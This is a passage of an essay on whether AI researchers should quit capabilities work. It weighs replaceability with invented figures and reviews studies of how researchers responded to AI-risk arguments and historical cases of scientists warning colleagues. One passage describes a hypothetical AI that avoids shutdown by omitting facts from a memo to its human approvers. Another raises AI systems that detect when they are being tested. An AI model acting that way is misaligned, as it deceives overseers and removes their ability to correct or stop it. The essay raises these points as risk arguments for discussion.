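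Carlsmith doesn't think the matter depends on that verdict. Employees usually strengthen whatever their company is doing, so if the company is harmful, they have reason to expect their own effect to be harmful too. But a particular job can have the opposite effect, and Carlsmith knows people at companies he considers worse than Anthropic who he thinks are right to work there. He leaves open the possibility that Anthropic should one day drop out of the race. He writes that if he concludes that joining was a mistake, he aspires to admit it and leave.

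One commenter found it "incredible" that Carlsmith had written a full justification for not working at Anthropic and then concluded the opposite. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections differently. The first commenter also objected that Carlsmith had skipped an obvious alternative, working against the companies, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss working for restraint from outside, and answers that safety research matters too and that companies can support restraint from within. He says less about why he in particular would achieve more at Anthropic than as an advocate, and he declines to explain how he weighed his other options.

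On LessWrong, a commenter under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting shares in Anthropic when he might have to conclude that its next model was unsafe. Carlsmith had said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford for the shares to lose their value. That reduces the temptation to judge the model safe, but refusing the shares would have removed most of it.

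### What the charge requires

A person can accept that the AI race is dangerous and still deny that their own job is wrong, as Carlsmith does. The charge that a researcher's work is harmful holds only if the field's work is harmful on balance and the researcher's share of it matters. The case for leaving also requires that the researcher have a better option.

Researchers usually have an alternative to capabilities work. 80,000 Hours lists government institutes, think tanks, non-profit research groups, universities and companies that build AI products without advancing the frontier. If the work is harmful, even an unrelated job would be an improvement. The choice is harder for a researcher who has real influence over the company's safety decisions, because leaving would mean losing that influence.

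An example shows how much depends on the other two conditions. Its figures are invented, except the world's population of about 8 billion and the roughly 60 million deaths each year.

If 5,000 equally productive researchers make ten years of progress, each accounts for 0.73 days of it. If a replacement would do 80% of one researcher's work, that researcher brings advanced AI forward by only 0.15 days, or about three and a half hours.

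Now suppose that delaying AI by a year would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, because safety researchers would use the time well. Bringing AI forward by a year would then cause 80 million expected deaths (1% of 8 billion), or about 32,000 for three and a half hours. Suppose also that AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, or 6 million a year. Bringing it forward by three and a half hours would save about 2,400 people, so on these assumptions the researcher does far more harm than good.

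With other assumptions, the result is reversed:

| Invented assumptions and results | Worried version | Hopeful version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in extinction risk from a year's delay | 1 percentage point | 0.1 percentage points |
| Share of yearly deaths that AI would prevent | A tenth | All |
| Expected deaths from one researcher's speed-up | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Deaths the same speed-up prevents | 2,400 | 24,000 |
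| Balance | 29,600 more deaths | 20,800 fewer deaths |

Replaceability changes the size of the net effect but not whether it is good or bad. If the replacement would do 99% of the work, the worried version gives 1,600 deaths caused and 120 prevented, which is still bad. Whether the effect is good or bad depends on how much a year's delay would lower the risk compared with how many lives AI would save in a year. If AI would prevent every death, the harm and benefit are equal when a year's delay lowers the risk by 0.75 percentage points. If it would prevent a tenth of them, they are equal at 0.075 percentage points.

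The calculation doesn't include the overall level of risk. Two colleagues might both put the chance of extinction at 20% and still disagree about whether faster work does harm, because one expects safety researchers to use an extra year well and the other expects them to waste it. Delay could even raise the risk. 80,000 Hours mentions that computing power might keep growing during a slowdown, making later progress dangerously fast.

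A researcher's influence inside the company can also change whether the work is harmful on balance. In the worried version, a researcher who also lowered the risk of extinction by about four in a million would cancel out the harm. It is hard to imagine how anyone could measure an effect that small, so neither the researcher nor the critic can be sure of it.

The example leaves out future generations, and counting them would make extinction far worse. It also treats causing a death like failing to prevent one, which most people don't do. And it leaves out differences between researchers. Someone who discovers a better training method may speed up AI development by weeks, while someone in IT support may hardly affect it.

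### How confidently one may accuse

A speaker who believes the worried version has good reason to say so. Tens of thousands of expected deaths would be a terrible result for anyone's career, and "my share is tiny" doesn't answer that concern. But the speaker shouldn't present the result as fact, because changing a few assumptions in ways that informed people might accept turns it into tens of thousands of lives saved. It would be fair to say, "I think your work probably does serious harm, mainly because I expect safety researchers to make good use of any extra time," so the colleague knows which assumption to dispute.

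Confidence that all the conditions hold also falls with each one added. Someone who is 80% sure that the field does harm, 80% sure that a colleague's share matters and 80% sure that the colleague has a better option is only about 51% sure of all three, if the three claims are independent. That is enough to start a conversation, and perhaps to ask the colleague to think about leaving, but not to blame them, because blame also requires that they knew better and had no good excuse.

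The speaker has a much stronger position when the colleague supplies the estimate, as Elverlin's developer did. Elverlin could ask how that estimate fitted the developer's job without having to defend a forecast of his own. A colleague who believes the hopeful version and can explain why has at least answered the question, and the speaker then has to argue about AI rather than the colleague's character.

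## What happened when AI researchers heard the arguments

Since early 2022, a few people have presented the case for AI risk to AI researchers and recorded their reactions. Even a good argument may not change a researcher's opinions or job. If it does have an effect, the researcher might agree that there is a danger, take up safety research, or stop doing capabilities research, but none of these guarantees the others. For example, moving from medical imaging into safety research doesn't slow frontier AI development, and a researcher might leave a pretraining team to write video games instead of doing safety research.

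### Accepting the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, 92 of them were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The other five came from recommendations.

The random selection only determined who got an email. Gates guessed that fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought that those who did were friendly people with time to spare who liked discussing their work, wanted to help, or wanted the payment. The emails didn't mention AI safety, so at least people didn't volunteer because they already cared about it. Two-thirds of the interviewees worked only at universities and 38 were PhD students, so most did not train frontier models.

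Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers struggle to express goals like these mathematically, so the system may pursue something slightly different.

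In the second argument, the same AI notices that its plans fail when people shut it down. If a human has to approve its plans from a one-page memo, the AI can leave out anything that might make them refuse. It doesn't need a survival instinct to do this, because most goals are easier to reach if nobody switches it off. Safety researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

Of the 97 researchers, 55 called the first argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 called the second valid. These counts are generous because saying "valid" even once counted as agreeing. At least 18 people also called the first argument invalid at another point.

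People who objected to the first argument often said that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, test systems before releasing them, or avoid writing such a bad objective. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. The most common answers to the second argument were that designers would avoid creating such incentives and that people or other AIs would monitor the systems. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse. Many assumed that governments or AI companies were already handling the problem or eventually would.

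Someone who says that testing will catch the problem has already accepted that there is a problem. Reasonable next questions are who is doing the testing and whether it would work on a system that can detect that it is being tested.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently do so by thinking that a 2% risk deserves attention and that estimates of 50% are far too high.

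Many respondents didn't know the safety literature. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name, and 63% were equally unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. People who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to call the risks overstated, so Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

The evidence that reading about AI safety makes researchers more worried is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with safety terms accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Worry may also lead people to read about safety. About one in ten respondents were safety researchers, who would naturally know the terms and be worried.

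### What they believed afterwards

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 researchers, and 82 replied. 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs (Gates 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*).

This is encouraging, but a yes-or-no question doesn't show which beliefs changed or in what direction. Of those who had accepted the first argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the sceptics may have been persuaded, but others may just have found the subject interesting, or decided that AGI was possible without coming to fear it.

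They were also answering the person who had paid them for a pleasant hour's conversation, and may have said it mattered out of politeness. There was no control group either. During those months, OpenAI unveiled the image generator DALL-E 2, and a Google engineer publicly claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient. Interviewees whose views had shifted in the meantime might have found it hard to say how much of the change was due to their interview with Gates.

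Gates found that the best predictor of who would report a lasting effect was whether they had said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Neither a researcher's sympathy with the arguments nor their guess about when AGI would arrive helped predict it. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said they had changed their mind, but that figure is inflated because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have done so.

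Field ran the only experiment here with random assignment. After asking respondents for their views, he gave each of them one of four short texts to read:

- a summary of fears about alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- an older warning about several new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
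- a WIRED article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, as a baseline

Field then asked the experts for their views again. Their concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts about danger didn't clearly raise concern more than the WIRED article did. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews. Some see AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expect it to become more like an agent with its own drives.

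That may be right, but the experiment was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a shift of half a point on the five-point scale. Participants also read a passage that took less than five minutes, with nobody there to respond to their objections. One reader objected that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and in a conversation the other person could have offered some.

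Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible of the four, but they didn't clearly change their minds after reading it. High ratings may therefore not mean that a text persuades, which is a reason to be careful with a pilot study by Gates and Burns (2022), *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*. The study asked 28 conference authors to rate several introductions to AI safety, and they preferred technical texts by machine-learning researchers. A series by Jacob Steinhardt about how AI systems change as they grow came first, and an essay by Joe Carlsmith, which effective altruists tend to admire, came last. The participants disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on extinction, and asked for empirical evidence.

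Gates and Burns measured how much readers liked each text, agreed with it and learned from it, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Commenters pointed out that Steinhardt barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about extinction, so his text may have come first because it says little that anyone would dispute. One noted that a text that wasn't about AI risk could have come first on these measures. Another suspected that readers were partly rating each writer's standing, and suggested testing this by swapping the names on the texts. Gates agreed that status seemed important, but doubted they would have the time and money to test it.

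### Taking up safety work

Gates also discussed with 55 of the interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Three already did, and 13 were interested but had conditions. Almost all of the 13 wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive.

In the follow-up, 12 of the 82 people who replied, or 15%, said the interview had caused them to take new actions in their work. Gates found it strange that none of these 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview. This could well be chance, because 11 of the 13 people who had expressed interest answered the question, and at the overall rate only one or two of them would have acted. Still, expressing interest to a friendly interviewer doesn't seem to be much of a commitment.

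Nobody published what the new actions were. They might have been anything from reading a paper to changing fields, and the question didn't cover whether they were related to safety.

Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) gives more detail but fewer measurements. As a student in Tübingen, Germany, he had 100 to 200 conversations, from short chats in front of a poster to invited talks, most of them with PhD students. People were more open than he expected, and he often learned something from them, especially about existing research on making AI systems robust.

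He found that people took him less seriously if he began with extinction. Conversations went better when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to control a system or see what is happening inside it. Many of these still reached extinction after half an hour or so. He also stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some researchers worry, which he thought felt less like a sales pitch.

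People then often asked how they could contribute. Hobbhahn had most success when he suggested something close to their own research, such as reward design for someone working on reinforcement learning. But even people who agreed the problem was really big and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they did. PhD students have to publish, and in 2022 safety research was a risky choice for an academic career. Some instead described their existing research as safety research, which Hobbhahn admits he has done himself. So counting the people who say they have moved into safety would probably overstate how many have.

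Hobbhahn knows of people who entered the field because of conversations with him, but he doesn't say how many. In a later comment on his post, he guessed that "probably still less than 1 in 10" people meaningfully change their actions. He was mainly describing lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, not AI researchers, and had talked to few academics since writing the post.

Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive in his experience, though he had talked to only a handful of professors. Other evidence on seniority is mixed, so rank is a poor reason to assume a colleague won't listen. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that in AI Impacts' 2022 data, researchers with at most five years' experience were more concerned. In the interviews, though, Gates found that age made little difference, and that people at higher-ranked universities were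 more sympathetic to the arguments.

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that held one-to-one calls with experienced machine-learning professionals to get them into safety research sooner. Arkose spoke to 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, and reports that 78% said their first call had sped up their involvement.

Arkose said in a funding application that 52% of the professionals filled in a feedback form after their call, and that 79% of those reported that the call had sped up their involvement in safety work. If the calls made no difference to anyone who skipped the form, the share for the whole group would be about 41%. These people had also agreed to a call with an organisation that openly helps people into safety work, so many were presumably heading that way already. Arkose would have counted speeding up a professor's involvement by one to three months as a great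 outcome, which is a much smaller goal than changing an unwilling person's mind.

Arkose also asked people six months later what they had done. It reported a variety of concrete actions but didn't publish its full analysis. Arkose closed for lack of money. Funders gave it little explanation, and it guessed that they may have feared that clumsy outreach would make senior researchers less interested in safety. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

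### Stopping capabilities work

No published result from these projects shows how many people stopped doing capabilities research after hearing the arguments.

| Source | Beliefs about the risk | Safety work | Stopping capabilities work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates, interviews | Reactions at the time, and a yes-or-no question months later | Interest at the time, and unspecified "new actions" later | Not measured |
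| Hobbhahn | His impressions | His impressions | Not measured |
| Field | Before and just after reading | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gates and Burns | Agreement with each text | Not measured | Not measured |
| Arkose | Not reported | Self-reported acceleration | Not reported |

Most of these people weren't trying to get researchers to stop their capabilities work. Gates asked whether researchers would work on alignment, and Hobbhahn thought it unreasonable to ask academics to drop their current research. Hardly anyone directly asked researchers to stop, so the low rates of changed behavior don't show that direct requests fail.

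Around the time of Gates's interviews, however, one effective altruist, a behavioural scientist, proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that the movement try to recruit all capabilities researchers into safety research until somebody solves alignment. Volunteers would talk to the researchers one by one, learn which arguments worked, and train new volunteers to do the same. The movement would also try to make safety research more prestigious than capabilities research.

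A commenter strongly advised against an organised campaign of private conversations with AI researchers. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, and the field included hundreds of thousands of people if engineers were counted, so talking to everyone might take millions of hours. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. Researchers might also see the campaign as weird or even unethical, and become more confident in dismissing the risk.

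A collaborator on the plan replied that fewer than 1,000 people were responsible for most progress in general capabilities, and that volunteers could practise on less important people first. The commenter granted that this made the task more feasible, but still expected good salaries to outweigh good arguments. At the rate Arkose later managed, 1,000 first calls would take about five years, even with people who had agreed to talk.

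The commenter also questioned whether it matters much if people stop doing capabilities research. If each doubling of the effort in a field produces the same amount of progress, one more researcher makes a much bigger difference to a small field than to a large one. With 30,000 people in capabilities and 300 in safety (invented figures), someone who switches adds about 0.33% to safety research and removes about 0.003% from capabilities research. Almost all the benefit of switching would then come from the added safety work.

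If only 1,000 people drive the frontier, however, one of them switching removes 0.1%, which is no longer negligible. The calculation also assumes that the person is as good at safety research as at their old job, and that the safety field has room for them. The collaborator mentioned one training programme that had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants.

Like Altman, other laboratory leaders have publicly acknowledged the danger and carried on. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An intelligence explosion would be a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

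### How far the 2022 conversations still apply

Gates's interviews and Hobbhahn's original post predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Three-quarters of Gates's interviewees thought AGI would arrive eventually, but only about a third of those expected it within 50 years. Fewer than half of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, so Gates was introducing the subject to many of them.

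*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than staff at frontier AI companies. The interviews recorded opinions and didn't test whether a conversation could change them. Because the study sought out leading researchers, we can't compare its results with Gates's to find a trend, but these researchers were plainly already familiar with the subject.

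Gates suspected that the interviews had more lasting effect on people who were new to AI safety. If so, the same conversation would probably have less lasting effect today, at least at a frontier laboratory. But people can now see what AI systems do, and Hobbhahn found that the subject became easier to discuss as capabilities grew.

The gap between agreeing with the arguments and acting on them seems more likely to have lasted, because it never depended much on whether people had heard the arguments. A PhD student who agreed with Hobbhahn in 2022 still needed publications, and laboratory employees persuaded by a friend in 2026 would still lose their salary if they quit.

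### Warnings that attract builders

Telling someone that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity also tells them that it could become extremely powerful. The listener may believe AI will be powerful but doubt that it's dangerous, or believe both and decide to build it before somebody less careful does. The commenter who criticised the recruitment plan also feared that mass outreach would give reckless people the idea of racing towards AGI.

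In February 2023, Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

The New York Times article *Ego, Fear and Money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) independently supports the claim about DeepMind. It reports that Yudkowsky introduced two DeepMind founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010. Thiel became one of the company's first backers.

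Sam Altman took the warnings about superhuman machine intelligence seriously and concluded that he should build it. In a February 2015 blog post that recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May, he wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and their cofounders announced OpenAI that December.

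These examples don't show that warnings sped AI up on balance. Altman may have been teasing a critic, and Legg was interested in AGI long before he met Thiel. DeepMind might have found another investor. People also remember the readers who founded companies and forget those who read the same books and went into safety research or avoided AI altogether. And all these people were founders and investors, not employees whose friends had raised concerns about their jobs.

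The interviews offer weaker evidence of the same risk. Thirty of Gates's interviewees said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked four of the nine, and all four gave the estimate later in the conversation, so they may have changed their minds. Gates found that people rarely worried about AGI unless they believed it would happen, but wanting to build it also requires that belief. If any of the 12 people who took "new actions" had started training bigger models, that would also have counted as a new action in the follow-up.

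How much this matters depends on who is listening. A member of a pretraining team already knows that AI may become very powerful and is working to make it so. A talented student who hasn't chosen a field calls for more care. Hobbhahn usually opened by asking people to notice how quickly language models were improving and to imagine them ten years on, and a recruiter for an AI laboratory could begin the same way.

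## How scientists in other fields warned their colleagues

The people who raised AI risk with AI researchers mostly presented arguments and let the researchers decide what to do. In other fields, scientists have asked colleagues to drop a particular experiment or keep a particular result quiet, and letters, emails and interviews record what happened next. The four cases below show what the recipients of these warnings were thinking. They can't show how often such warnings succeed, because they are famous, and a warning that works at once, or that a colleague ignores without anything going wrong, rarely leaves a record.

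### Robert Pollack telephones Paul Berg

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was trying to join DNA from two unrelated species, which nobody had done before. Some of the DNA came from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. That June, his graduate student Janet Mertz took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She told the class that she planned to copy SV40 genes inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a young instructor on the course, was horrified. Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Mertz hadn't seriously considered the danger before. She was already uneasy about genetic engineering, and she told Berg she would not continue the project.

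Pollack also telephoned Berg and asked why he was doing "this crazy experiment". In an oral history, Berg recalled thinking, "this is stupid; this is bunk." He said in Discover magazine that he had told the caller to go to hell, but Time's *Doomsday* reports that he "listened politely". He saw no reason to stop. Early batches of polio vaccine had accidentally exposed millions of children to SV40, and nobody had traced any tumours to it. Berg also said he wanted to get new genes into mammalian cells and had never meant to put the virus into bacteria.

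But Berg knew Pollack well and didn't feel he could brush him off, so they kept talking by phone. When Berg suggested molecules that couldn't leave the cell, Pollack answered that bacteria in the gut might pass the genes on anyway. Berg then consulted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who had been warning about germ warfare. Lederberg said that the danger was possible and that Berg had to take responsibility for it, and he did not tell Berg to go ahead.

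At a summer school in Sicily, about 80 people drank beer and argued about Berg's plans until midnight. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) cites an account in which they were so absorbed by the ethics of human engineering that Berg could hardly raise the health hazards. Francis Crick, the most eminent person there, said nothing, even when Berg asked for his opinion. In the DNA Learning Center's *Reaction to outrage over recombinant DNA, Paul Berg*, Berg explains that he eventually concluded he could not say "with one hundred percent assurance" that the experiment carried no risk.

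Berg's laboratory carried on after the call, and four months later, in October 1971, his colleague David Jackson joined SV40 to bacterial DNA in a test tube. That winter, Berg suspended the next step, which was to put the new molecule into living cells. He later said he probably wouldn't have done so if Jackson hadn't been leaving for a job in Michigan, so perhaps the best-known private warning in modern biology worked partly because of Jackson's move.

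Accounts differ on what Berg gave up. Cobb says Berg dropped only the transfer into bacteria and continued with the mammalian experiment, which interested him more. Berg and Yi say that the laboratory put the molecule into neither bacterial nor mammalian cells.

### From one experiment to a moratorium

Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* arguing that scientists shouldn't do experiments that are dangerous and unnecessary. They never sent it because they were afraid that James Watson, the director of Cold Spring Harbor, would retaliate (Pollack and Cobb, 2022, *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*).

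Berg and Pollack helped organise a meeting on laboratory hazards at the Asilomar conference centre in California in January 1973. Berg told the participants that not even trying to define the hazards would be "to play Russian roulette". Francis Black of Yale replied that precautions would slow down cancer research, and that the research might save enough lives to justify even five or ten deaths. Barnett's case for fast AI is similar, but AI puts many more people at risk.

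Berg's decision had reassured some people because they thought no other laboratory could do the work. But in 1972 Mertz and another Stanford scientist, Ronald Davis, had found a much easier way to join DNA, and in March 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used it to copy foreign genes in *E. coli*, working with bacterial genes instead of a tumour virus. By October, they and John Morrow, one of Berg's students, had done the same with frog DNA. Morrow hadn't told Berg, who was upset to lose the credit for being first. Mertz could probably have copied foreign genes before any of them. She had made suitable molecules in June 1972 but destroyed them for safety.

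Boyer announced the first results at a conference in June 1973. Several participants were worried, and the organisers wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for advice. Berg gathered a small group at MIT in April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In July, the group published a letter asking scientists to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources) until an international conference could assess the risks. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause.

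About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 and decided, though not unanimously, that recombinant DNA research should resume under strict rules. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required better laboratory containment and weaker bacteria for riskier experiments. Researchers found within a few years that the dangers were minimal.

In three years, Berg had gone from dismissing a request to leading one. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls Asilomar "near-mythic" as a model of scientists governing themselves. Asilomar deserves some of that reputation as an example of persuasion, but not as an example of a private warning preventing a disaster, because the disaster Pollack feared was very unlikely.

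### Leo Szilard asks for silence about fission

Szilard worried about nuclear weapons for years before anyone knew how to make one. In 1935, he proposed that physicists in friendly countries share dangerous results only with each other, and predicted that people would think it was too early to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his ideas were unworkable and found secrecy distasteful.

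In January 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee without a job, learned in New York that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, these could split more atoms, and a chain reaction might produce a bomb. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the subject secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was more cautious to assume that it would happen.

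On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, explaining that a chain reaction could lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". In this tentative first approach, he asked for almost nothing. He wrote that American physicists were discussing whether to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if they decided anything.

Two days later, Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came in the following weeks. Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski later said they had assumed that Szilard's idea "was abandoned" and that they "simply published". Their March paper in *Nature* reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

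In March 1939, just after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold back the Columbia papers, which reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality but accepted that he was outvoted. When a French paper reported the same finding, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

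On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf cabled Joliot's colleague Hans Halban, a close friend, and proposed that everyone submit papers as usual but ask the journals to delay printing them. The submission date would protect each group's claim to have been first, and cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but agreed to go along with it, and a group in Washington promised to withhold future results.

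Joliot cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because a news service had already told the American press about the Washington group's findings. Szilard answered that those findings concerned a different, harmless effect. Joliot considered the matter again and replied that they should publish. In a letter later that month, he accepted an agreement in principle but said it would have to bind every laboratory that might work on the problem.

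Weart also describes reasons that Joliot didn't put in his cables:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all, whereas nuclear power was a nearer prospect.
- They needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing.
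- They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

They also thought laboratories everywhere were racing them to the same result. Only the Columbia group was.

The Columbia papers came out in April, and the French followed with an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. That month, two groups of German physicists wrote to their government about the uses of uranium.

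### What changed in 1940

Secrecy became a precaution against an actual enemy when Britain and France went to war with Germany in September 1939. Joliot's own group withheld its work on how to build a reactor. At Columbia, Szilard asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Fermi resisted until George Pegram, the senior physicist there, took Szilard's side. A later German measurement wrongly suggested that graphite was unsuitable, and publishing the American figure might have exposed the mistake.

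In May 1940, the Princeton physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether he should withhold a paper on what turned out to be a route to plutonium, and then withheld it. The physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to which American journals sent sensitive papers before printing them. Szilard's position had barely changed since the previous spring, but the war now strengthened his case, and a respected colleague and the journal editors supported him. Weart notes that the physicists' self-censorship took over a year to become fairly complete.

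The result was secrecy, though, and not restraint. American and British scientists went on to build the bomb.

### The people He Jiankui told

In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by altering a gene called CCR5. Other scientists condemned the experiment as reckless, partly because editing can cause unintended changes that a child may pass on. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

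Cohen (2019) reported in *The untold story of the circle of trust* that Ryan Ferrell, the publicist He Jiankui hired, listed about five dozen outsiders who had known or suspected that He was working to create gene-edited babies before it became public.

Some of the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's project objected to it. In February 2018, he told Matthew Porteus, a gene-editing researcher at Stanford, that a hospital ethics board had approved it. "I was angry at his naivete, I was angry at his recklessness," Porteus said in an account published by Sentinel Colorado. Porteus urged him to talk to senior colleagues in China. Mark DeWitt, a biophysicist at Berkeley, says he also tried to dissuade He Jiankui. In a draft paper, He Jiankui thanked DeWitt for "editing the manuscript", but DeWitt denies having edited it.

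Others knew about the work but tried to stay out of it. Two months after the meeting with Porteus, He Jiankui told Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, about the pregnancy in an email titled "Success!" Associated Press' *Chinese scientist told U.S. Nobelist about gene-edited babies* reports that Mello said he was glad for him but would "rather not be kept in the loop". Mello also told He that he was risking the child's health, but remained an adviser to He's biotech company for another eight months.

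The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) reported that Michael Deem, a Rice University bioengineer who had supervised He Jiankui's doctorate, had encouraged him and played a large part in the project. Deem's lawyers deny that he designed or carried out gene-editing studies. The biologist Paul Knoepfler, quoted in BioSpace's *The Other Shoe Dropped*, doubted that He would have gone ahead if Deem had strongly disapproved.

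Nobody can test Knoepfler's guess, but it fits what went wrong. He Jiankui could choose which advice to take, and a man who had trained him was apparently more encouraging than Porteus. The objections also had no consequences. Porteus heard nothing more and assumed that He had dropped the plan. Porteus also knew that He was talking to William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, and assumed that Hurlbut was discouraging him. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus said. Mello objected after a pregnancy had already begun.

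Porteus was right to suggest that He consult senior colleagues, but he left it to He to do so. Chinese investigators later found that the ethics approval was forged. If Porteus had called the hospital or the Chinese authorities, they might have discovered the forgery before the twins were born.

### Kate Adamala and mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth mostly uses one of them. For instance, it builds proteins from left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such reversed molecules and could reproduce.

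In 2019, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and three other researchers won a $4 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to work towards a mirror cell. *The Who, What, When, Why, Where, and How of Mirror Life* (Bhat, 2025) reports that months of conversations with other scientists convinced her that such a cell could threaten life on a huge scale, and she stopped the work.

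Immune systems recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to attack it either. If it found enough food it could digest, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. People who build artificial cells aren't usually experts on immunity or ecology, so they could easily overlook these dangers.

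In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) warned the whole field about mirror organisms. Its 38 authors include people who had hoped to make mirror cells, other pioneers of synthetic biology such as Craig Venter and George Church, and immunologists such as Ruslan Medzhitov. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to create them. They did not object to making mirror molecules for medicine. They published well before anyone could build a mirror bacterium, which they thought would take at least a decade.

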